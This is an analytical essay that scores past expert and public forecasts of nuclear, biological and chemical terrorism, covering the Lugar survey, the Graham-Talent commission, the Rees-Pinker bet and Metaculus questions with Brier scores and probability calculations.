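Bunn could be so relaxed about the exact probability because his 2006 article put the cost of a terrorist nuclear attack at $4 trillion. At 29 percent, the expected loss is $1.17 trillion over ten years. At 1 percent it is $40 billion, or $4 billion a year, which would still justify a lot of spending on prevention. But with six attempts and Mueller's one-in-a-million chance of success for each, the expected loss over ten years is only about $23 million. Mueller accepts that it can be worth reducing even a small risk of catastrophe, but he thinks some risks are low enough to ignore. His example is Britain's nuclear submarines, which hardly any American worries about even though they could kill millions of Americans at any time.

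## The 2005 Lugar survey of 85 experts

Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, ran the expert survey whose average answer matched Bunn's 29 percent. It is more representative than a list of quotations like Mueller's because Lugar published the low answers along with the high ones. On average, the experts were less alarmed than Allison or Perry, but press reports made them sound more alarmed than they were.

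### How Lugar chose the experts

Lugar sent out 132 questionnaires for *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005) in late 2004 and early 2005. He expected at least 50 replies and got 85. He and his staff picked people whose opinions he respected, from the left and the right, including several dozen outside the United States. He left out serving officials, partly because some of the questions were provocative. He published the respondents' names but not who gave which answer.

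Lugar stressed that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll of the entire national security community". His aide Dan Diller later described it as a kind of hearing, according to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024), a reanalysis from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

Lugar also had a cause to promote. He and Senator Sam Nunn, one of the respondents, had created the programme that paid to secure and destroy weapons in the former Soviet Union, and Lugar hoped the survey would draw attention to such work. Of the 84 people who answered a question about their own country's spending on non-proliferation, 66 said it was too low and none said it was too high.

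The respondents also included Allison, Falkenrath, Carter, Woolsey and Cohen, who had all warned about these weapons before, so the survey isn't independent confirmation of their warnings.

Few respondents seem to have calculated their answers. Carl Bialik emailed about two-thirds of them for *Pondering the Chances Of a Nuclear Attack* (The Wall Street Journal, 2005), and none of the handful who replied said they had used any computation. James Dobbins of the RAND Corporation called his answers "guesstimates". Gerald Steinberg, an Israeli political scientist, said he broke each scenario into stages and estimated the odds of each stage, which is closer to Bunn's method. Anthony Cordesman, a former Pentagon intelligence official, skipped many of the probability questions because he thought their wording would exaggerate the danger.

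### What the experts estimated

Between 79 and 83 people answered each of the questions about attacks.

| Event | Mean, 5 years | Median, 5 years | Mean, 10 years | Median, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world | 16.4% | 10% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 19.7% | 10% | 32.6% | 20% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% | 15% |
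| Terrorist dirty bomb affecting a major portion of a city | 27.1% | 25% | 39.8% | 40% |

The median given for the risk of a chemical attack within ten years is probably a mistake. Booker and colleagues count only 35 of the 80 answers in Lugar's chart below 20 percent, which would put the median at 20 percent or higher.

Two of the four events would not necessarily be WMD terrorism. A dirty bomb could affect a major portion of a city without killing many people, and a government could carry out the nuclear attack. Lugar asked separately who was more likely to be responsible for a nuclear attack, and 67 of the 85 respondents said terrorists. We can't infer a probability from that share of experts, because someone who gave that answer might have thought terrorists accounted for 51 percent of the risk or for all of it.

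If the 67 attributed between half and all of the risk to terrorists, and the other 18 between none and half, the average share attributed to terrorists was between 39 and 89 percent. If both groups also gave similar overall forecasts, the mean estimate for nuclear terrorism alone was roughly 12 to 26 percent over ten years. Bunn's 29 percent, which also covered only nuclear terrorism, was somewhat higher than the experts' average.

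### The 70 percent headline

Lugar wrote that the combined risk of some kind of WMD attack was "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. These figures were his own summary, as he never asked the experts for a combined estimate. News organisations led with the figures. A Reuters story, carried by MSNBC as *Experts warn of substantial risk of WMD attack* (2005), wrongly reported that the experts had given them when asked about all four kinds of attack together.

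He didn't explain how he got them, and Booker and colleagues say that no combination of the means or medians produces them. But the simplest combination comes very close. If the four risks are independent, the chance of avoiding every kind of attack is the product of the chances of avoiding each one. Using the medians, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75) = 0.48 over five years, and

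1 − (0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60) = 0.67 over ten.

If the ten-year chemical median was actually 20 percent, the second result is 69 percent. Lugar had warned that multiplying the risks out was wrong because they were not independent, but his figures are almost exactly what that method would have produced.

The risks probably overlap, since terrorists who can get radioactive material are also more likely to get other weapons. This overlap lowers the combined risk. In the extreme case, where none of the other attacks would happen without a dirty bomb as well, the ten-year risk would be just 40 percent. A Lugar aide told Reuters that 70 percent was "a very conservative estimate". That description is defensible only if one uses the mean estimates, which give a combined risk of 61 percent over five years and 80 percent over ten when the risks are treated as independent.

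Much of the headline risk came from dirty bombs. Without them, the medians give a combined risk of 31 percent over five years and 46 percent over ten, if the remaining risks are treated as independent.

The experts forecast a roughly steady danger. At a constant yearly risk, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear attack over five years becomes 19 percent over ten, and the median ten-year answer was 20 percent. For dirty bombs, 25 percent becomes 44 percent, and the median answer was 40 percent. Some coverage nevertheless suggested that the danger was growing. Agence France Presse announced a "sharp rise" in the chance of a nuclear attack, and Lugar himself described the risk of a WMD attack as increasing over time.

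### Disagreement among the experts

The experts behind these averages disagreed enormously. One put the ten-year chance of a nuclear attack at zero and four put it at 100 percent. For a chemical attack, three said zero and three said 100 percent. Booker and colleagues estimated the individual answers from Lugar's charts and found that the kind of weapon and the length of the period together explained only 8 percent of the variation. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between the respondents.

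Answers also clustered around 50 percent. On the ten-year nuclear question, 13 of the 79 answers were between 50 and 59 percent, while only one was between 40 and 49 and one between 60 and 69. People often say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea, and some of these experts may have done the same.

The 13 respondents who gave answers in the fifties and the four who said 100 percent account for at least 13 of the mean's 29 percentage points. The other 62 averaged about 20 percent. The median is therefore a better guide to the typical respondent's view. It also happens to match the guess of the columnist Nicholas Kristof, who bet Allison $5 that there would be no attack but wrote that if he were "guessing wildly" he would say 20 percent over ten years.

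### How the forecasts scored

No nuclear, major biological or large dirty-bomb attack occurred before the ten-year forecasts expired in early 2015. Whether a major chemical attack occurred depends on how one reads the survey question.

Islamic State's chlorine attacks of 2014 killed too few people to qualify, and its mustard attacks came after the deadline. The chlorine bombs that its predecessor set off in Iraq in 2006 and 2007 are better candidates and fall within both the five-year and ten-year periods. Johnston lists 15 bombings, with 115 deaths and 854 injuries, but the explosions apparently caused nearly all the deaths. UN News' *Secretary-General condemns terrorist chlorine bombings in Iraq* (2007) reports that bombings in March 2007 wounded or sickened more than 350 people, but that additional casualties in earlier attacks were "relatively low".

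Johnston also lists nine poisonings of food at Afghan police posts and academies in 2012 and 2013, which killed 53 people. The poison itself caused these deaths, but the attacks killed about six people each on average, so it is a stretch to call any of them a major chemical weapons attack. Someone who reads the survey question literally could count one of these cases, but it seems more reasonable to count none, because Lugar evidently had in mind a single attack that killed many people with chemicals.

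The table gives the Brier scores both ways.

| Event | Mean, 5 years | Median, 5 years | Mean, 10 years | Median, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.085 | 0.040 |
| Biological | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.106 | 0.040 |
| Chemical, if no attack counts | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.093 | 0.023 |
| Chemical, if one counts | 0.638 | 0.723 | 0.483 | 0.723 |
| Dirty bomb | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.158 | 0.160 |

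The experts' nuclear forecasts scored much better than Perry's 0.25 and Allison's 0.26, even though the experts were also forecasting attacks by governments. Their median answer works out to about 2.2 percent a year, close to Jeffrey Lewis's 2 percent for terrorists alone.

Michael Krepon, a respondent who co-founded the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, was harsher about the group's record. In Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), he wrote that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the five-year estimates to be valid. That isn't quite fair, because even treating the four attacks as independent, the five-year medians implied a 52 percent chance that none would happen.

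The experts' forecasts of how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons received less attention and were much less accurate. The median forecasts were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. By early 2025 the only possible addition was North Korea, which announced during the survey that it had nuclear weapons and tested one in 2006. Only eight of the 77 experts who gave a ten-year forecast, and three of the 63 who gave a twenty-year forecast, had predicted fewer than two new nuclear powers.

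Nearly all the respondents predicted too many new nuclear powers, which is better evidence of excessive pessimism than the absence of attacks. But their errors weren't independent. Many may have expected Iran to get a bomb and its neighbours to follow, and one respondent wrote that if Iran succeeded "the race will be on".

Richard Falkenrath told The Wall Street Journal that experts had "some leg to stand on" when they compared risks but none when they gave an absolute number. The survey's comparisons don't look very good either. The experts thought a dirty bomb was the most likely attack and a chemical attack was about as likely as a biological or nuclear one, but the only events that came close to fitting any of Lugar's descriptions were chemical.

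### The Johns Hopkins reanalysis

Booker and colleagues concluded that the experts' predictive ability was poor, citing in part that hardly any of them answered zero, although no attacks took place. That test is too strict for probability forecasts.

They also used the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for the number of times a rare event occurs in a given period. If the expected number of attacks is m, the chance of none is e^(−m). They took the experts' mean probability as m. For nuclear attacks over three five-year periods, this gives

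e^(−3 × 0.164) = 0.61.

If the survey's estimates were right, the chance of going 15 years without a given kind of attack averaged about 0.54 across all four weapons. That average led them to say that the estimates were no better than flipping a coin, but it doesn't measure how accurate the estimates were.

Several of the ten-year results are also wrong. The table compares the published chance of no attack with the result of applying the same formula correctly. The last column subtracts the experts' mean from 1, which is more accurate because the mean is already an estimate of the chance of at least one attack.

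| Weapon | As published | Recalculated | 1 minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Biological | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Chemical | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Dirty bomb | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Average of the four | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

All of these figures put the chance of each type of attack within the decade below 50 percent. If the mean estimates were right and the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all four was about 20 percent, and it was higher if the risks overlapped. The lack of attacks is therefore some evidence that the experts' estimates were too high, but not very strong evidence. When Booker and colleagues made an illustrative update for the years without an attack, the mean ten-year estimate for a nuclear attack fell only to 23.2 percent. Their conclusion that the experts predicted poorly fits the forecasts of new nuclear powers much better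 than the forecasts of attacks.

Their criticism of the survey's design is more convincing. Almost everyone answered almost every question, although nobody was an expert on all of them. Lugar didn't define "major" or "numerous", and he asked for single numbers with no range or explanation. His office later refused a request for the anonymous individual answers, citing privacy, so nobody outside it can check whether the people who gave high numbers had better reasons than the rest.

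Booker and colleagues also found 119 documents from 2005 to mid-2023 that cited the survey. Only 14 criticised it, 15 raised doubts but used the results anyway, seven praised it, and 83 cited it without comment. Some of those 83 mention it only in a footnote or a reading list, so the count somewhat exaggerates how many people accepted the numbers uncritically. But of the 94 documents that quoted specific figures, only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied.

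Some authors misread the results. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) collect examples in the appendix to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The Bellona Foundation, a Norwegian environmental group, reported the combined figure of 70 percent as the chance of "a nuclear terrorist act". A paper by Edieal Pinker applied the worldwide nuclear estimate to the United States alone. A blog post for the Homeland Security Digital Library reported a 30 to 40 percent increase in the likelihood of an attack, but the experts had estimated the likelihood itself.

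A more recent survey avoided some of these problems. Open Nuclear Network (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the superforecasters. These numbers can't be compared directly with Lugar's, because a single terrorist bomb would probably kill far fewer than 10 million people. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words explaining the forecasts, so later readers can see why the two groups disagreed.

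## Biological attack by 2013 or 2020: the Graham-Talent commission and the Rees-Pinker bet

Lugar's experts thought a major biological attack was about as likely as a nuclear one. In December 2008 the Graham-Talent commission, which Congress had created, judged a biological attack more likely and expected terrorists to use a biological or nuclear weapon within five years. The astronomer Martin Rees had already publicly offered to bet that a biological disaster would happen by 2020, and the psychologist Steven Pinker accepted in 2017. No terrorist caused mass casualties with a biological weapon by either deadline. Rees and Pinker did not settle their bet until 2025, because nobody could prove where COVID-19 had come from.

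### The commission's forecast

Former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent led the nine-member Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which also included Graham Allison. In six months, the commissioners and their staff interviewed more than 250 officials and outside experts. The summary of their report, *World at Risk* (2008), opens with the forecast that, unless "the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The commissioners added that terrorists were more likely to get and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one.

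If "more likely than not" means 51 percent, the forecast implies a risk of about 13 percent a year, which is higher than Perry's rate and nearly twice Allison's. It is also well above the estimates of Lugar's experts, whose medians imply a 19 percent chance of at least one biological or nuclear attack in five years, if the two risks were independent. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since Lugar asked about a biological attack with numerous deaths and the commission set no minimum death toll.

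The commission's evidence was mostly about motive and opportunity. Al-Qaeda had run an anthrax programme and was probably still interested. Biotechnology was spreading and becoming more powerful. Laboratory security was poor even in the United States, where government auditors had checked five laboratories that handled the most dangerous organisms and found that two had only three or four of 15 security controls in place. The commissioners also reproduced an official planning scenario in which anthrax kills more than 13,000 people, but such a scenario does not estimate how likely the attack is.

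The commission was fairly candid about the evidence against its warning. It wrote that Aum Shinrikyo's failure was a reason not to exaggerate the threat, and that officials and experts believed no terrorist group could yet carry out a mass-casualty biological attack. But it worried that a group could quickly gain this ability by recruiting a skilled scientist, so it thought the country should worry more about biologists turning to terrorism than about terrorists learning biology. This is reasonable, but the commission's only example was the anthrax letters, which fell far short of mass casualties.

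None of this yields a probability. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out within days that the commissioners never explained in over 100 pages how they reached "more likely than not", except to say that they had talked to many experts. Milton Leitenberg was not one of them, according to The Register's *Censored scenes from the Congress WMD report* (2008). Cato's objection seems right. The commissioners mentioned "the difficulty of quantifying the bioterrorism threat", although they had quantified the overall risk in the opening sentence of their summary. Bunn's inputs were guesses too, but he published them, so a reader could change one and see how the result changed.

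### What would have counted as an attack

One commissioner, Henry Sokolski, who ran a research centre on non-proliferation, signed the report with reservations. In *Additional View of Commissioner Henry Sokolski*, he agreed that biological terrorism was more likely than nuclear terrorism. But he thought the main danger was the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and that the commission had spent too little time on it.

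A month later, he criticized the forecast itself. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, he said it depended on a government estimate that covered anything from one letter bomb with a few victims to a nuclear attack, which was "extremely unlikely", and that also allowed for no attack at all. Graham had already said, at a discussion in December, that the anthrax letters killed only five people but cost billions of dollars. That is a fair point about the damage a small attack can do. It also suggests that Graham would have counted another set of anthrax letters as fulfilling the forecast, which is surely not what most readers took "weapon of mass destruction" to mean. Some newspapers made the forecast more alarming. The Register quotes the Houston Chronicle as reporting that the United States could "expect" such an attack, although the commission had said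 "somewhere in the world".

The forecast came true only on the loosest reading. In April and May 2013 two Americans, acting separately, posted letters containing ricin to President Obama and others, but nobody fell ill. The commission had listed ricin among biological weapons, but it had also written that most pathogens and toxins need processing and a means of delivery before they can cause large numbers of casualties, a standard that a few contaminated envelopes don't meet.

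The commission's later statements also suggest that it had a much larger attack in mind. In its January 2010 follow-up, it warned of an attack, probably biological, that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies" (Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, 2010). No such attack had happened by the end of 2013, or by December 2026.

So the forecast was wrong as the commission seems to have intended it. Its Brier score is 0.26 if the commission meant 51 percent and 0.49 if it meant 70 percent. If the ricin letters count as an attack, the scores are 0.24 and 0.09, respectively.

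### Had the world acted decisively?

The forecast applied only if the world failed to act "decisively and with great urgency". Unusually, the commission itself later provided a way to check whether this condition was met. Congress extended the commission for a year, and at the end of that year Graham and Talent published a report card on what the government had done with the commission's recommendations.

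They gave 17 grades: four As, four Bs, four Cs, one D, three Fs and an incomplete for policy towards Pakistan, which it was too early to judge. An A meant the government had adopted a recommendation or taken significant steps towards it, and an F meant no attention or action. The three Fs were for preparing a rapid response to a biological attack, reforming how Congress oversees homeland security, and recruiting national security specialists.

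Those grades average slightly better than a C, but Graham and Talent called the lack of a rapid response to biological attack the most significant failure, and they considered biological attack the most likely danger. They wrote that the risk had continued to grow since 2008, and that the administration had taken nuclear terrorism seriously but had shown "no equal sense of urgency" about a large biological attack. That phrase is close to the wording of the original condition. By the commission's own standard, the world had not acted decisively by January 2010, so the forecast still applied.

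There are some reasons for doubt. The report card graded the US government rather than the world, although the commission had addressed most of its recommendations to the president and Congress. Graham and Talent were also campaigning for a bill and for more vaccine funding, so they had a motive to grade harshly.

A more serious problem is that the grades cover only the first 14 months of a five-year forecast. The government may have done much better between 2010 and 2013, and the United States did kill bin Laden and many of his lieutenants in those years. But the commission had mainly asked for other measures, such as tighter rules for laboratories and faster production of vaccines. It had also argued that one recruit with the right training could make a terrorist group dangerous, and killing al-Qaeda's leaders does not obviously prevent a group from finding such a recruit.

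The worst grade is also less relevant to the forecast than it seems. Vaccine stocks affect how many people an attack kills, but they make an attempt less likely only if good preparations deter terrorists. The biological recommendations most relevant to prevention got mixed grades: an A for reviewing the security of dangerous organisms, a B for strengthening the treaty against biological weapons, and a D for oversight of high-security laboratories. Graham and Talent plainly didn't think these steps amounted to the decisive action the commission had called for, though someone determined to excuse the forecast could say they did. It seems fair to hold the commission to Graham and Talent's judgement and score the forecast as a miss.

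The commission's failed forecast was not very independent of Allison's, however. Its five-year period falls entirely within his ten-year one, he helped write it, and the same campaign against al-Qaeda affected both.

The report card also made the threat sound closer without giving new evidence about biological weapons. In 2008 the commission had accepted that no group could yet carry out a mass-casualty biological attack. In 2010 Graham and Talent wrote that developing and using bioweapons was "well within their present capabilities", but contradicted this in the next sentence by saying that al-Qaeda would acquire the capability if it recruited skilled scientists. The recent plot they cited was the failed attempt to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, which involved an ordinary explosive. They also wrote that plans must assume that what was likely "WILL occur" unless the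 trajectory changed. This is defensible as a rule for planners, but it turns a forecast of slightly better than even into a certainty. Jane Harman, the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on terrorism risk, had already responded to the original report by saying it was "time to retire the fear card".

### The terms of the Rees-Pinker bet

In the early 2000s Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on Long Bets, a website for long-term public wagers, that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, and that those six months would begin before the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Casualties included people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead, so the prediction could come true with far fewer than a million deaths. Natural epidemics did not count.

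Rees fervently hoped to lose the bet. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article he wrote with Pinker, Rees (2021) recalls that Pinker accepted it in 2017 for a stake of $400, with the winnings going to charity.

The Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets* allows only even odds. A bet at even odds shows at most which side of 50 percent each person is on, and with only $400 for charity at stake, it can't show even that with much confidence. The timing also favoured Pinker. A 50 percent chance over 18 years works out to about 3.8 percent a year, but he accepted with less than four years left, when a 50 percent chance required a yearly risk of at least 16 percent. He could have accepted Rees's original estimate and still thought this was a good bet.

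Rees based his prediction mainly on what people would be able to do. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, quotes his original argument that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. Rees worried less about organised groups than about "individual weirdos" with the mentality of people who write computer viruses, and he expected regulation to be about as effective as drug laws. In the later article he added that biotechnology, unlike nuclear weapons, doesn't require large, conspicuous equipment. He also pointed out that rare, extreme events account for most of the risk, so a long run of good years can be misleading.

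Pinker argued that if an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, "the odds are stacked against it". The few successful biological attacks had been small. In the largest by number of victims, a cult in Oregon contaminated restaurant food in 1984, making 751 people ill but killing no one. Few people want senseless destruction, he wrote, and only a fraction of those have the skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous organism. Complicated plots also tend to go wrong. He suspected that forecasts of doom were common partly because people see pessimists as responsible and optimists as naive.

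Pinker's argument about motive is a good reply to Rees's argument about capability, because millions of capable people are harmless if almost none of them want to kill. But it applies only to the terrorism half of the bet, since even a careful scientist with no wish to harm anyone can make a mistake.

### How COVID-19 complicated the result

COVID-19 easily passed the threshold of a million casualties. Pinker had won the bet if the virus came from animals, and Rees had won if it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, but the two men agreed at once to wait because neither thought he could rule out a leak.

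In 2022 Rees and Pinker adopted a substitute test, under which Rees would win if at least two of 11 named public health agencies had said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. They took it from a question by a user called Tamay on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Pinker (2024) explained in *Betting men* that this gave them a fixed criterion and a deadline for a bet that had turned out to be "too-vague-to-settle".

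The new rule was clear, but it depended on agencies' statements, and the pandemic could easily have come from a laboratory without two of the listed agencies saying so. Ridley, who thinks a leak probably caused the pandemic, went through the list and found that most of the agencies had taken no position and were unlikely ever to take one. The list included the Chinese agency and Public Health England, which no longer existed.

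The Metaculus question resolved as "no" in January 2025, so Pinker won under the agreed rule. Later that month the CIA said that a laboratory leak was "more likely" than an animal origin, as DW reported, but this came too late to affect the bet, and the CIA was not one of the 11 agencies anyway. By then both men had moved towards Rees's side of the factual question. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory, and Pinker put the chance of a leak at 0.6, though he still expected to win.

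Scientists still dispute the origin of Covid-19. According to Carlson's *Animal spillover?* (2026), the release of former official Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries revived the dispute in July 2026. In October, Weissman's *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (2026) gave odds that strongly favour a research-related origin. If Weissman is right, Rees should have won the bet on its original terms.

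### Why accidents and attacks need separate questions

Even a proven laboratory leak would not show that Rees had been right about terrorists. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a mass-casualty attack at 10 percent and of an equally large accident at 1 percent, and another has the two numbers the other way round. They disagree about almost everything that matters for policy. Yet on Rees's question they give the same answer,

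1 − (0.90 × 0.99) = 0.109,

or about 11 percent, provided the two risks are independent. If a leak then causes a pandemic, both get a Brier score of 0.79. If nothing happens, both get 0.01. The joint question can't distinguish them in either case.

Separate questions about attacks and accidents would distinguish the two forecasters. After a leak, the first would score 0.01 on attacks and 0.98 on accidents, and the second 0.0001 and 0.81. Attacks and accidents have different causes too. The risk of accidents depends on the number of laboratories and the quality of their safety procedures, while an attack also requires someone who wants to kill. A policy can push the two risks in opposite directions, as when a government builds more laboratories to prepare for bioterrorism.

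Neither Rees nor Pinker thought terrorists had released the virus, so Pinker would have won a bet on bioterrorism alone, without any dispute over whether the virus leaked from a lab in Wuhan. Rees never gave a separate probability for bioterrorism, so nobody can score him on it.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates combined causes in a similar way at the Munich Security Conference in February 2017. He said epidemiologists saw a "reasonable probability" that within 10 to 15 years a fast-moving airborne pathogen, whether it came from nature or from a terrorist, would kill more than 30 million people in under a year. COVID-19 fell well short of that toll in any single year. The period he gave ends between 2027 and 2032, and a natural pandemic would fulfil the warning without providing any evidence about terrorism.

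### Public forecasting questions

Metaculus users also answered narrower questions about biological terrorism, most of them before AI became the main reason to ask. The table shows four questions from Metaculus' *Pandemic series* (2016) and a related one by a user called Anthony (Anthony, in *Pandemic series*). Those four resolved as "no", and no devastating bioterror attack had taken place by 2025.

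| Event | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with a genetically engineered virus by 2020 | 32% | 0.10 |
| Terrorist group reportedly obtains a viable bioweapon sample by early 2019 | 29% | 0.08 |
| Reported theft of a potential bioterror agent in the United States by 2020 | 15% | 0.02 |
| Bioterror attack on crops or livestock by 2020 | 5% | 0.003 |
| Devastating bioterror attack by 2025 | 15% | 0.02 |

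These scores are much better than the commission's, but mostly because the probabilities were lower. If all five estimates were right and the events were independent, there was about a one-in-three chance that none would happen, so the fact that none did is only weak evidence that the users were too pessimistic.

The 32 percent forecast looks the hardest to defend. Forecasting closed in June 2017, about two and a half years before the deadline, so 32 percent implies a risk of roughly 14 percent a year. That is slightly more than the commission's, for a kind of attack that no terrorist was known to have carried out. It was also higher than the 29 percent that Metaculus users gave to a terrorist group reportedly obtaining any viable sample. The two forecasts don't necessarily contradict each other, since the deadlines differed and a lone attacker or a government might have used the virus. But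 obtaining a weapon is normally easier than obtaining one and using it, and the 81 people who answered the virus question may not have thought much about the steps in between.

Averages can mislead here, as they did in Lugar's survey. On crops and livestock, the median Metaculus forecast was 5 percent, but a minority gave much higher numbers, which raised the mean to 9.3 percent. Metaculus users gave 15 percent on the theft question, which counted only publicly reported thefts.

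*Going Viral*, a 2022 article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argued instead that the pandemic had probably not changed the prospect of bioterrorism much, and that such attacks had been rare and were likely to remain so. It gave no deadline or number, so it is no easier to score than the vague warnings of bioterrorism.

One of the older questions, Metaculus' *Will synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030?* (2019), is still open. The forecast stood at 25 percent in October 2025, or about 7 percent a year for the time remaining. Its threshold is ten thousand times lower than Rees's. Newer estimates, such as GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, start instead from what AI systems might help an attacker do.

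## What the scored warnings have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main forecasts. It lists first those that could be fulfilled by a small attack, a threat or an attempt, then those that needed a large attack, and finally warnings with no deadline. An asterisk marks a number that stands in for words such as "very likely".

| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Probability | Yearly rate | Did it happen? | Brier score |
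|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 1998 | WMD use in the United States, including small incidents | Early 2003 | 90%* | 37% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Clinton, 1999 | Attempted use or threat of a chemical or biological attack | About 2004 | 90%* | 37% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Clinton according to Clarke, 2000 | Chemical or biological attack in the United States | Ten years | 100% | n/a | Yes, if the anthrax letters count | 0 or 1 |
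| US letter to the UN, 2003 | Attempted CBRN attack by al-Qaeda | April 2005 | 80%* | 55% | Disputed | 0.04 or 0.64 |
| National Intelligence Council, 2004 | Terrorist use of readily available chemical and biological weapons | 2020 | 80%* | 10% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Allison, 1995 (conditional) | Nuclear terrorism against American targets | End of 1999 | 80%* | 29% | No | 0.64 |
| Intelligence officials, autumn 2001 | Attacks on America worse than those of September | One year | 95%* | 95% | No | 0.90 |
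| Rees, early 2000s | A million casualties from bioterror or bioerror | End of 2020 | 50% | 3.8% | Disputed because of COVID-19 | 0.25 |
| Allison, 2004 (conditional) | Nuclear attack on America | 2014 | 51%* | 6.9% | No | 0.26 |
| Perry, 2004 | Nuclear terrorist strike | 2010 | 50% | 10.9% | No | 0.25 |
| Lugar's experts, 2005 (median) | Nuclear attack by anyone | 2015 | 20% | 2.2% | No | 0.04 |
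| Lugar's experts, 2005 (median) | Major biological attack | 2015 | 20% | 2.2% | No | 0.04 |
| Lugar's experts, 2005 (median) | Major chemical attack | 2015 | 15% | 1.6% | Probably not | 0.02 |
| Lugar's experts, 2005 (median) | Large dirty bomb | 2015 | 40% | 5.0% | No | 0.16 |
| Bunn, 2006 | Terrorist nuclear explosion | 2016 | 29% | 3.4% | No | 0.08 |
| Garwin, 2007 | Terrorist nuclear explosion in an American or European city | Ten years assumed | 89% | 20% | No | 0.80 |
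| Lewis, 2007 | The same | Ten years assumed | 18% | 2% | No | 0.03 |
| Graham-Talent commission, 2008 (conditional) | Terrorist use of a weapon of mass destruction | End of 2013 | 51%* | 13% | No, as evidently intended | 0.26 |
| Metaculus users, 2017 | Attack with an engineered virus | 2020 | 32% | 14% | No | 0.10 |
| Allison, 2017 | Nuclear terrorist attack anywhere | End of 2024 | 51% | 9.7% | No | 0.26 |
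| Laqueur, 1996 | Terrorist use of weapons of mass destruction | None | "Almost certainly" | n/a | Small attacks only | Cannot be scored |
| Manningham-Buller, 2003 | Crude CBRN attack on a major Western city | None | "Only a matter of time" | n/a | No clear case | Cannot be scored |
| Cheney, 2009 | Attempted nuclear or biological attack on an American city | None | "High probability" | n/a | No known attempt | Cannot be scored |

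Forecasts of small attacks did well, but they were easy to get right. Terrorists carried out or attempted about eight CBRN attacks a year between 1990 and 2024, so it was safe to predict that they would continue. Officials were also right that al-Qaeda's leaders wanted these weapons.

No forecast of a large terrorist attack came true. Rees might have deserved to win his bet, but only because of a possible laboratory accident rather than an attack. When no attack happens, the lower estimate always scores better, so the fact that Lewis outscored Garwin doesn't show that he understood terrorists better.

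Eight of the large-attack forecasts gave a probability of at least 50 percent, and Graham Allison wrote or helped write four of them. He also answered Lugar's survey, and Bunn was his colleague at Harvard. According to the Belfer Center's *Grand Terrorism*, Carter co-chaired and Zelikow directed the study group behind the 1998 article on catastrophic terrorism. Both worked at the center, which Allison ran. These forecasters may have agreed because they had all seen the same good evidence, but their forecasts are still closer to one repeated judgement than to several independent ones.

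### Where the numbers came from

Of these forecasters, only Bunn published a full calculation. Allison introduced his 2017 forecast with the words "my gut tells me". Mueller quotes Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, who cited "a gut feeling" in July 2007 when he warned of a dangerous summer. That April, George Tenet said he presumed al-Qaeda was in the United States but couldn't prove it, and called this his "operational intuition".

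Some of those who gave warnings were more interested in how to respond to the threat than in how large it was. A memo by Carter, Deutch and Zelikow (1997), *First Meeting on Nov. 25; Plans for Next Meetings*, records that their study group wanted to recommend responses, "not to analyze the threat further". That was reasonable if someone else had already done the analysis, but the article that followed gave no probability.

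Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, doubt that anyone can do such an analysis. An insurer can estimate the risk that a young driver will crash because it has thousands of past crashes to count. Nuclear terrorism has no past cases, and the nearest comparisons, such as thefts of nuclear material, are few and badly documented. Downes and Hobbs conclude that any numerical estimate is misleading, however skilled the analyst, and that models are useful mainly for showing where people disagree.

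Governments have to decide how much to spend on prevention, and any decision implies some rough view of the odds. Researchers can also test the experts who estimate those odds. Bier's *Calibration of Expert Judgments in Counterterrorism Risk Assessment* describes asking experts for ranges that should contain the true answer 90 percent of the time, on questions that terrorism databases could settle. Researchers then gave more weight to the experts who did well, or widened everyone's ranges until they contained the true answer as often as they should. Most of these methods were more accurate than an individual expert. An expert who does well on questions about ordinary terrorism may still be wrong about an unprecedented attack, but doing badly is a reason to trust an expert less on both.

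### Why the estimates were high

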